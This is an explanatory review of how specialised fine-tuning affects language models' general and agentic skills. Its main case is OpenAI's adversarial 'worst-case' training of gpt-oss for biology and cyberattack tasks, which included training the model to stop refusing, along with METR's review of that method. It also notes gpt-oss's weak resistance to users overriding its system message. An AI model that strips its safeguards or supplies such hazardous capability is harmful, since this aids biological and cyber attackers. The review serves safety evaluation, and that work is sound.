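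The two studies also measured different things. Harmon and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, whereas CapTrack found many of its largest losses in refusals, response length and conversation. A large model might retain facts better than a small one yet change its behaviour just as much. Harmon and colleagues compared model sizes using models released by other developers, while for CapTrack, Thede and colleagues trained every model themselves on the same data. This makes CapTrack the better-controlled study, although its largest models come from only two families.

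Overall, Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. Continued pretraining on maths or code caused low to moderate losses, with maths causing more. Models that had learned to reason from a broad mixture of data tended to forget less than those trained narrowly on code. Some of the measured loss came from badly formatted answers, so the figures may overstate the loss of knowledge.

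### Biology and drug development

The biology studies give more evidence about how narrowly a model learns its new subject than about its general skills. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 small models on three tasks: predicting how a genetic variant leads to disease, choosing a promising drug target, and working out what a protein does. Each model combined a language model with a second network trained on DNA, gene activity or proteins.

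The researchers tested every model on cases like those in its training data and on cases unlike them. In the drug-target task, for example, they used one disease, a liver cancer, only for testing.

SFT kept improving performance on familiar cases long after it stopped helping with unfamiliar ones. On the disease-pathway task, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from about 68% to about 90% on the pathways it had trained on, while its accuracy on new pathways peaked early at about 73% and then fell back to about 68%. In the drug-target experiments, the drop from the peak was about 18 points. Repeating the same examples seems to have caused the decline, because adding new examples on the protein task did not cause one. RL after SFT recovered part of the loss on unfamiliar cases.

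Whether training raises knowledge scores, as the first part of the hypothesis predicts, can depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. Here, an evaluator who tested only familiar pathways would have seen steady progress while the model was becoming less able to handle new ones.

The results don't show a loss of general skill, because even the "unfamiliar" cases were the same kind of biology task, and the decline was measured from a peak score during training, not from the original Qwen model's score. Fesser and colleagues took the drug-target task from a benchmark in which an agent uses tools, but simplified it by giving the model all the information at once. They graded only final answers and acknowledge that a model could have reached some of them through shortcuts.

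TxGemma provides clearer evidence of a general loss. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) trained Google's open-weight Gemma-2 models to predict properties of possible medicines, such as whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. They made two versions of the 27-billion-parameter model. They trained TxGemma-Predict only on drug questions, with answers such as "(B)" or a number, and TxGemma-Chat on a mixture of 30% drug questions and 70% general instructions.

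On MMLU, the original Gemma-2 scored 75.4%, TxGemma-Chat 73.9% and TxGemma-Predict 53.6%. Under Harmon and colleagues' assumption about guessing, the original answered about 67% of the questions correctly without guessing, and TxGemma-Predict only 38%. This is the largest loss of general knowledge among the specialised models discussed here. TxGemma-Predict could still hold a conversation, but its replies got worse when a prompt did not follow the expected format.

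Badly formatted answers can't explain the drop on MMLU, because the researchers took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. A bias towards A and B could explain part of the drop, since more than half of the drug examples were two-way choices with the answer "(A)" or "(B)", while MMLU questions also use C and D. The model scored too high to have ignored C and D completely, as even perfect answers on the other half of the questions would give only about 50%. Shuffling the options or comparing accuracy by letter would show whether there was a milder bias.

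The Chat version's general ability came with weaker predictions. Its median score on the drug tasks was about 11% lower than the Predict version's, though still about 30% higher than the original Gemma-2's. Wang and colleagues trained both versions on the same total amount of text, so the Chat version had less than a third as much training on drug questions. This difference may explain the 11% gap, and a longer run with the same mixture might have closed it.

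The same paper describes Agentic-Tx, a system that plans, searches and calls 18 tools to answer questions about medicines. Gemini, a much larger general-purpose model, does the planning, and TxGemma is one of the tools it calls, so the system isn't evidence that TxGemma kept its agentic skills. The design suggests that losing those skills matters less if a specialised model could still supply knowledge to another model that does the planning.

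It is unclear how much TxGemma contributed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 20.1% on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, while Gemini alone scored 17.9%. The system could also search the web and look up molecules, so the small improvement may have come from those tools.

### Which studies tested multi-step work

Most of these studies did not test the skills that an agent needs. The table lists the most demanding test of general or agentic skill in each one and whether it compared a specialised model with the model it started from:

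| Study | Field | Compared with its starting model? | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weerawardhena and colleagues | Security | Yes for Primus-Base, no for Foundation-Sec and DeepHat | Questions answered in one reply |
| Yang and colleagues | Security | Only for Primus-Merged | Questions that combine several supplied documents |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Security | Yes for the 32B model, no for the 8B | Questions answered in one reply |
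| Thede and colleagues | Law and medicine | Yes | Conversations and tool calls over several turns |
| Harmon and colleagues | Mainly code, maths and reasoning | Yes | Multiple-choice questions |
| Fesser and colleagues | Biology | No, compared stages of training | Biology problems with all information supplied |
| Wang and colleagues | Drug development | Yes | Multiple-choice questions |
| *Cyber-Zero* (2025) | Security | Yes | Whole security tasks |

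CapTrack comes closest to testing agentic skill in law and medicine. Its tool-use measures check whether the model picked the right tool and filled in its inputs correctly, and some of its tests run over several turns. But it does not include a whole legal or medical task for a model to complete. The MiST paper states that it offers no comprehensive test of tool use or long agentic tasks, so the small losses it reports on IFEval and MMLU do not show whether those skills declined.

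Only *Cyber-Zero* tested whole tasks before and after specialised training, and it found an improvement. He and colleagues report in their survey that the model gained 13.1 points on CTF challenges. The fine-tuned agents were better at reading messy output from tools and less likely to get stuck. These are agentic skills, so training in a hazardous field does not have to damage them. However, the training included practice at multi-step work, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a model trained only on security facts.

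*Cyber-Zero* also tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, an agent model that other developers had trained to fix software problems. It scored lower than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on every set of security tasks, although it could still follow basic instructions. The paper's explanation is that finding flaws in code requires more exploration and different tools than repairing it.

This looks like the negative transfer that Shen and colleagues measured, in which practice with everyday tools made a model worse at using scientific ones. But SWE-agent-LM started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which may already have had the lower scores. Running the Coder model on the same tasks would show how much the software training changed them.

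None of the eight studies trained a model mainly on a field's facts and then tested the original and fine-tuned versions on whole tasks in that field. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the losses on IFEval and in multi-turn conversation how many tasks a model would fail. Llama's 13.5% loss in instruction following might ruin a long task that depends on exact commands, but make little difference if the agent can read an error message and try again.

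## The direct test: OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes closer to an evaluator's real situation than any of those eight. Wallace and colleagues published it on 5 August 2025, alongside the model. They trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, once for biology and once for computer security, and compared the resulting models with the original. The security comparison included whole tasks.

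The biology scores rose, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could search the web. The security scores barely changed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining security failures to weak agentic skill, which raises the question of whether the training had weakened that skill.

### The assumed attacker and the choice of training

The skilled, well-funded attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagine also has strong RL software and can collect expert material. A lack of expertise, more than a lack of money, would probably keep this attacker from building a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover.

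The scenario leaves out at least one route to a dangerous model. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models that reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights. Someone else could then build on those weights without paying for the retraining.

Wallace and colleagues used RL rather than training the model mainly on questions and answers, and let it use a web browser for biology and a command line for security. They expected further RL to improve particular skills without changing the rest very much, because the model had already been through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks. RL also tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, because the model learns from its own attempts.

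The model practised with tools throughout training, so the study is only a limited test of the hypothesis, which concerns training that adds knowledge without practice in planning or tool use. Even if the model kept all its general skills, that would not show that continued pretraining or question-and-answer training is harmless.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining might have added knowledge that RL could not. They have some indirect evidence that the gain would be small. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology material in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in that of o4-mini, one of its closed models. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about as well as each other on biology. They differ in other ways, so this comparison is a weak substitute for testing further pretraining directly.

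OpenAI's researchers also say that their training largely preserved the model's reasoning. They describe checking this on a version trained only to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA. This took mild tuning of the training settings, so a careless attempt might have done more damage.

The GPQA check is too narrow to show that general skills survived. It concerns the anti-refusal version, and the biology and security versions went through much more training. GPQA also barely tests the skills that a long task requires.

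### Biology: fewer refusals and more searching

The biology tests were sets of questions, and Wallace and colleagues compared model scores with those of human experts. For two of the tests, the lower or only expert baseline in the table is the 80th percentile, the score that about four in five experts did not exceed.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|
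| Long-form questions on biological risk | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus of experts) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline |

The largest improvement was on the long-form questions, where the score rose from zero to above the expert baseline. The released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, but much of the ability to answer was already in its weights.

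Wallace and colleagues explain the overall improvement in two slightly different ways. In their biology results, they credit both the loss of refusals and greater ability in biology. Later, when they compare biology with security, they attribute most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. If the later explanation is right, the study is only modest evidence for the first part of the hypothesis, that training in a field adds knowledge of it. A model that looks up a fact can answer correctly without having learned it in training.

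The browser also complicates the second part, that such training weakens general skills. Searching the web, reading the results and deciding what to search for next are agentic skills that the training was meant to improve, so it may have strengthened this kind of tool use even if it weakened another.

The model still debugged protocols below expert level, even though Wallace and colleagues had aimed part of the training at this skill. They also tried using more compute at test time, by having the model answer the multiple-choice questions several times and taking the most common answer. This should remove occasional slips, but the scores did not improve. The remaining mistakes were probably consistent ones, caused by missing knowledge or a repeated error in reasoning, for example.

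None of the four tests required the model to complete a long piece of laboratory work, so they could not show whether it had become worse at whole tasks. The outside evaluator SecureBio included some agent-based challenges in its testing. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, the adversarially trained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model without such training, but was less reliable than OpenAI's closed model o3. Detecting a loss would require the released gpt-oss's results on the same challenges.

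### Computer security: almost no improvement

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the easier capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional ones for testing. They made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3.

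The emulated networks were harder. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints. The two accounts differ on whether any model succeeded when given hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies that some did, while OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints".

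Wallace and colleagues then tried several other ways to raise the security scores. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, both as written and after gpt-oss had reworded them to be closer to its own output. Neither version helped. Letting the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best brought only a minor gain. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

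Training on answers far from a model's own style is one suspected cause of forgetting. If that had held SFT back, rewording the solutions should have helped. It didn't, which suggests a different obstacle, although the reworded solutions may still have been too unlike the model's own writing.

An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

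share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts and α reflects how independent they are. If α is 1, every attempt counts as a fresh chance. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones, because the model would often repeat its earlier mistakes. From their fit, they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws in private, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed long before then.

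### Did the training damage agentic skill?

Browsing and the removal of refusals helped most in biology but helped little in security. The original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and it found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues looked at seemed to have little to do with security knowledge. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited on slow commands, or gave up early and guessed the flag. It also made tool-use errors, such as parsing problems. On the emulated networks it underused the hints, and it sometimes abandoned an approach that was going well.

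These mistakes could mean that the model lost agentic skill during training, or that it was never good enough at long tasks. Wallace and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They were not surprised that further training on security problems added little, because gpt-oss had already had a great deal of general agentic training.

Most of the published data also support this reading. The original model failed on every network without hints too, as did o3, which had not been through this training. The trained model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, whereas serious damage should have lowered it. These results nearly rule out a collapse like Goedel-Prover's, because a model that had almost stopped calling tools could hardly have kept its score on challenges it must solve at a command line.

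The released model also had clear weaknesses before any adversarial training. It scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, but OpenAI reports 67.8% and 49.2% on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a test in which the model handles customer-service requests by calling functions. It was also worse than o4-mini at following the system message, the top-level instructions for a conversation, when a user tried to override it. OpenAI tested this with short adversarial prompts, so the results are only loosely relevant to the ignored hints.

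Still, a flat score can hide moderate damage. In the earlier worked example, the gain in knowledge cancels the loss of reliability when the chance of getting each execution step right falls from 98% to about 95.2%. The reasons for failure still change:

| | Finishes the task | Has a knowledge gap | Has an execution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 66% | 33% |
| After training | 23% | 39% | 63% |

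Some attempts have both problems, so the rows add up to more than 100%. The success rate hasn't changed, but the model now fails mostly through bad execution. Someone who read only the later transcripts could easily conclude that security training had done no harm and that agentic skill had always been the limit. Wallace and colleagues describe the common failures without giving separate counts for the original and trained models, so their description fits both this case and the one they favour.

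Using pass@12 as the score also makes small losses harder to see. If a model's chance of solving a challenge falls from 30% to 20% per attempt, its pass@12 falls only from 98.6% to 93.1%, assuming independent attempts. Pass@12 is a sensible measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but a poor one for detecting lost reliability on challenges the model can often solve.

The score on the networks was already zero before training, so it could not fall. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each evaluation. A model with a true success rate of 5% on one network would fail all 30 about a fifth of the time, so the test could miss even a complete loss of that small ability.

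A few additional measurements would largely settle the matter:

- Scores for the original, anti-refusal, biology and security versions on the same general tests of instruction following and multi-turn tool use.
- Counts of each kind of failure before and after training, made by graders who don't know which version they are reading.
- Success per attempt, reported next to pass@12.
- The biology version's results on the security challenges. These would show whether training in one field weakens agentic skill in another, with little chance that new field knowledge would hide the loss.

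OpenAI may have already done some of this work. Wallace and colleagues say that it ran the anti-refusal version on several tests of coding and AI research, some of which require many steps. Those results could show whether removing refusals reduces agentic skill, and would be a better check than GPQA. They would not cover the additional training in biology or security, which should cause most of the damage if the hypothesis is right.

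An attacker might also get around some of these failures without more training. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model, and they note that agents do better when this software helps them track and divide their work. Ji and colleagues' agent solved 59 challenges instead of 39 after they improved its working environment. Software that warned gpt-oss about time limits or stopped slow commands might therefore recover some of the lost attempts, whatever caused the weakness.

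### METR's review of the method

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review its method. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. OpenAI counts 9 of the 17 as adopted. METR's table adds up to 8, possibly because METR considered one recommendation only partly addressed. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

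The most relevant request was for refusal rates before and after the training, with failures from refusal separated from failures from lack of ability. METR considers this request implemented because OpenAI published results for a version given only anti-refusal training. A rise in scores from the released model to this version comes mainly from greater willingness to answer, and any further rise in the version trained in a field comes from that training and its tools.

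But "lack of ability" still combines two problems, since it covers both a model that doesn't know how a type of encryption works and one that knows but lets its program time out. An evaluator who wants to know whether training has backfired has to separate these two problems as well, and the six urgent requests did not include that.

METR was also concerned about how much weight OpenAI put on ProtocolQA. The earlier model o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test was especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. METR asked for robustness checks and for training closer to the test. OpenAI did both and also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' abilities.

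A hidden loss of skill could matter a lot because so much depends on this one test. If the biology training made gpt-oss worse at reading a long protocol carefully, its ProtocolQA score would underestimate the worst case. But this damage can't fully explain why the fine-tuned model scored below the experts, because the released model did too.

METR also asked for clear criteria for the High classification. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. METR therefore counts five of its six urgent requests as implemented and this one as partly addressed.

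OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR's review did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

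The transcripts that OpenAI initially shared came from o4-mini after similar training, and METR does not mention seeing any from gpt-oss. METR's review is useful evidence that the method was reasonable, but it is not an independent check on why gpt-oss failed the security tasks.

### An old result and a design still in use

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below its High level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. Wallace and colleagues concluded in their 2026 ICLR paper that releasing gpt-oss had caused limited new harm, but that conclusion depends on a comparison with 2025 models.

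Open-weight models have also advanced since the gpt-oss test, in which the model failed every network scenario. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for October 2026. It also describes an experiment where the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

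Developers still use parts of the method. Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then reran its tests of hazardous capability. It found no new uplift in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks. The company does not mention further training to improve the models in those fields, so its study tests less of the worst case than OpenAI's did. Training for compliance alone may also do less damage to general skill.

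Even that step would add little for some newer models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Fine-tuning such a model in biology would allow a cleaner comparison than Wallace and colleagues could make, because lost refusals could explain little of the change in its score.

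Damage is also easier to detect in stronger models. The Decoder reports that open models matched older closed systems on the simulated networks in AISI's tests. An evaluator who repeated OpenAI's experiment with a model that completes, say, 40% of such tasks could detect damage as a drop in that score.

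## Preventing and repairing the loss

An evaluator who finds that training has damaged a model can change the training data, limit how much the weights change, or retrain the lost skill afterwards. They can also leave the model as it is and have another model do the planning. Researchers have tried all of these in harmless fields, but most of their tests measure knowledge or single replies, so there is much less evidence about long tasks.

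### Mixing in general data

The simplest remedy is to include general data in the fine-tuning set. If a share p of the training data is general, the model minimises

L = (1 − p) × L_domain + p × L_general

where the two terms are the average losses on the field's data and on general data. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, where p is zero, getting worse at the general data now raises the loss.

A very small share can be enough to preserve a model's ability to predict ordinary text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including court opinions, emails and maths problems. They varied p from 0 to 5% and measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on its pretraining text. Over 1,500 runs, this formula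 predicted the rise well:

rise in general loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of domain text, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text. More domain text causes more forgetting, and larger models forget less. B measures how much the general data helps. For court opinions, B is 263 and α is 0.78, so 1% general data divides the first term by (1 + 2.63)^0.78, or about 2.7, and 5% divides it by about 8. For maths problems, which look less like ordinary web text, 1% divides it by about 28.

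General data doesn't reduce E, which is about 0.05 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to restarting training with larger steps than those used at the end of pretraining.

Adding general text to the training data protected the model and barely changed its loss on the domain text. That loss sometimes improved when domain text was scarce, because the general text reduced overfitting. In one run, about 600,000 tokens of general text were enough. The general text had to be varied, since a small sample repeated many times protected the model less.

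Thede and colleagues used far more general data, which made up half of their legal SFT mixture, with less encouraging results. Compared with a purely legal mixture, the general data reduced forgetting for some abilities but increased it for others, particularly default behaviour and instruction following. Replacing the legal mixture with Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and answers, made the models better at keeping to output formats but slightly worse at following instructions.

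Both results can be right, because they measure different things. Bethune and colleagues averaged the loss over every token of web text, where tool calls are very rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a tool call, and fine-tuning raises the loss on those tokens by 5, cutting their probability to less than 1% of what it was. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, about a hundredth of E. A model could therefore almost stop calling tools without this measure showing any visible forgetting.

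General data also protects only the skills that it exercises, and web pages seldom show anyone calling a tool, reading the result and changing a plan. The source of the data may matter too. Bethune and colleagues mixed in the same data they had used for pretraining, but outsiders can't do this with Llama, Gemma or Qwen, whose developers don't publish all their training data. A substitute such as Tulu 3 contains answers in a different style, so training on it may change some of the behavior it is supposed to preserve.

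*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B was trained on the company's internal documents mixed with chat data. The chat prompts came from Tulu 3, and Qwen3-8B wrote the replies itself. Its own replies preserved its chat skills better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

Training on documents alone cut the model's IFEval score from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data, the score fell only to 79%, but the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to just 36%, compared with 43% for documents alone. Every mixture lowered the IFEval score, as did training on chat data alone.

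Preserving instruction following therefore took a much larger share than 1%, and it noticeably reduced domain performance. TxGemma-Chat showed a similar drop on drug questions, and Wang and colleagues found the largest declines on questions with numerical answers.

### Adding records of tool use

If general text contains too little tool use, a trainer can add records of a model using tools. Chung and colleagues used a hundred such records to restore most of Goedel-Prover's ability to make single tool calls. But Diao and colleagues found that training on tool use with ordinary supervised fine-tuning can damage other skills.

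*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports larger losses. The researchers trained small models to plan with a fixed catalogue of tools, using a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's score fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen3's from 75% to 46%. Gemma missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered only 4 it had previously missed, so its drop was more than random variation. Compression alone did not explain the drop.

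The paper suggests using a lower LoRA rank where general reasoning matters, because Gemma scored 69% at rank 8 and 67% at rank 32. The scores differ by two questions, which is too small a difference to support the advice.

Tool-use records may also give a model too little practice for long tasks. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined several leading public datasets and found that most of the tools in them only look up information. In more than 90% of the examples, few or no tool calls depended on the result of an earlier call. A model trained on such data gets little practice at carrying results forward or recovering from a bad step. Goedel-Prover's repair records were similarly narrow, which may be why they restored so little multi-turn skill.

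Shi and colleagues built a dataset with longer chains of tool calls, averaging 5.5 calls per example, compared with 1.7 to 2.8 in three existing datasets. Models trained on it did better on agentic benchmarks and needed less data. However, they started from pretrained Qwen3 models with no instruction training, so the results show that such data is better for teaching agentic skill, but not that it would protect a skill a model already had.

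### Limiting how far the weights move

LoRA indirectly limits the change to a model, because its update to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which can alter the weights in only a few directions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. It trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths with each method and measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science.

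After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the general questions. The model trained using LoRA with a rank of 256 solved fewer of the programming problems (22.4%) but scored higher on the general questions (61.7%). When the training text was maths, both models ended at about 61% on the general questions, but the fully fine-tuned model reached 29.3% on school maths problems, while the LoRA model peaked at 20.3%.

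*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) later reported that models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models even when both had learned the new task equally well, so slower learning can't be the only reason for LoRA's advantage. But with a high learning rate, LoRA could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still caused a substantial drop in old skills. Adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old data reduced that drop by about four percentage points, although stronger penalties slowed learning. Calculating the penalty from a broader range of old data made it work better. Like data mixing, the penalty therefore requires examples of whatever the trainer wants to protect. Thinking Machines also tried LoRA on its company documents, and the model learned less and still lost some of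 its ability to follow instructions.

Weight merging reverses part of the change after training. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the original weights W₀ and the fine-tuned weights W₁:

W = W₀ + λ(W₁ − W₀)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Merging requires no further training, so trying many values of λ takes little compute.

Thede and colleagues tested merging models by simple averaging and by several more elaborate methods, including TIES, which drops the smaller weight changes before combining models. They also tested LoRA with different ranks and learning rates. With both merging and LoRA, the settings that preserved more general ability lost more of the improvement on legal tasks. Neither approach selectively protected the most vulnerable skills.

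The legal side of this trade-off is less certain than the general side. Ordinary SFT improved Llama 8B's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by 9.6% relative to the original. The gains were only 1.5% for Gemma 12B and 1.2% for Qwen 14B, so there was little for merging or LoRA to give up in those models, and noise could have affected the result. (These figures also help with an earlier question, whether Qwen looked stable only because it had learned little. Gemma learned about as little on this test and still lost a good deal, so that can't be the whole explanation.)

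Merging doesn't always reduce the domain gain, as Primus-Merged showed in security.

CapTrack also tested a round of preference optimisation after SFT, which worked better for Llama than either LoRA or merging. On the legal data, it reduced the Llama family's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the original model's to 4.8% above it. Llama 8B's gain on LegalBench roughly doubled, to 18.9%. The further training improved both the legal and the general scores, perhaps because more than half of the preference data was general.

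However, the models only partly recovered their multi-turn consistency, and the medical results were erratic. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 8B's score by 17% on a test of classifying causal claims in medical papers, but after preference optimisation the score was 49% below the original.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

SFT on a model's own replies can still reduce its performance, even though RL's advantage over SFT seems to come from using the model's own attempts. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on replies it had written itself, and the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that this happens because any small batch of replies differs a little from the model's average behaviour. Each training step therefore changes the model slightly, and the stored replies gradually stop matching what it would write.

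On-policy distillation avoids this by having the model, called the student, write new replies throughout training. A second model, the teacher, grades every token. The penalty for a token is

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

where π is the probability that each model gives to the token. If the student gives it 60% and the teacher 5%, the penalty is log 12, or about 2.5. If they agree, it is zero. RL usually gives only one score for a whole attempt, so distillation provides much more detailed feedback. SFT also gives feedback on every token, but on text that the student might never have written.

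Thinking Machines used this method to repair the model it had trained on company documents. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts, which were unrelated to the company, came from Tulu 3.

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

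Distillation recovered four of the six lost IFEval points, and the model's score on questions about the company also rose. But the chat data had already prevented most of the damage. Repairing the documents-only model, which scored 45%, would have been a much harder test.

IFEval also scores single replies, and distillation may work less well on long tasks. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post on the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, reports that the token-by-token method is surprisingly brittle on long tasks. Yet the post also explains why learning from its own attempts should especially help a student model on these tasks. The student soon reaches situations that rarely or never occur in a teacher's records, so copying those records doesn't prepare it for them.

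Developers already use related methods on a large scale. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), more than ten specialised teacher models gave NVIDIA's flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, feedback on its own attempts during training. This lets a developer train specialists separately and then combine their skills in one model.

### Agents that lose tasks they once solved

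In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied distillation to agents that had lost abilities during RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and saved 100 copies of the model (checkpoints) during training. The final checkpoint answered 2,808 of the validation questions correctly, but 4,553 questions, 62% more, were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints.

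This gap probably overstates the forgetting. If each of the 100 checkpoints independently had a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three would get it right about 88% of the time. The larger figure could therefore include many questions that no checkpoint could answer reliably.

To recover lost abilities, Bian and colleagues train the best checkpoint as a student and use the others as teachers. They pick the teacher that solves the most problems the student currently fails, distil from it for a while, and choose again. The student learns only from its failed attempts, and only on problems where the teacher succeeds more often. Without this filter, most of the benefit on the search task disappeared.

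The method improved the average score in all five kinds of task they tried with the 3B model:

| Task | After RL | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search tool | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Solving maths problems with Python | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Online shopping | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| Simulated science tasks | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Household tasks | 88.5 | 91.0 |

Merging the checkpoints helped less than distillation. On one search benchmark, the best merging method raised the score from 42.1 to 43.7, and distillation raised it to 45.4.

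On 2,000 questions, a Qwen3-4B student regained 60 that it had been getting wrong but lost 45 that it had been getting right. The net gain of 15 could easily be chance, especially since the researchers had used the same questions to choose which version of the model to examine. The filtering also takes a lot of compute. If a fifth of the student's attempts pass the filter, the student and teacher together have to make ten attempts for every one used in training.

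These experiments are the strongest test of a remedy on multi-step work, with up to 50 turns in the household tasks. But the agents had lost abilities while practising the same kind of task, so the experiments don't show whether distillation would restore planning in a model trained on a field's facts. The obvious teacher for such a model would be its original version, as in Thinking Machines' experiment.

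### Consulting a specialist model as a tool

Some requests need both specialist knowledge and general skill, so losing either can ruin the answer. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning lowered general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. For example, before training on nutrition, Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of queries that were not about food, but afterwards it recognised only 10.7%. The paper's method, SFT-as-context, reduced the forgetting and kept the new skills.

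A developer can also keep the two skills in separate models, with a general model that does the planning and consults a specialist when a task requires domain knowledge. In the earlier worked example, this would combine the specialist's 85% chance of having the right knowledge with the original model's 98% reliability per step. If each of the three consultations adds one step, the pair would finish about 39% of tasks, compared with 23% for the original model and 14% for the specialist alone.

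Agentic-Tx, a drug-development system, uses Gemini as the planner and TxGemma as one of the tools. Gemini alternates between reasoning and tool calls, making up to eight calls per question. Each tool interprets the request, runs the specialist model or other software, and returns a structured answer. This suits TxGemma-Predict, which performs poorly when a prompt departs from its usual format.

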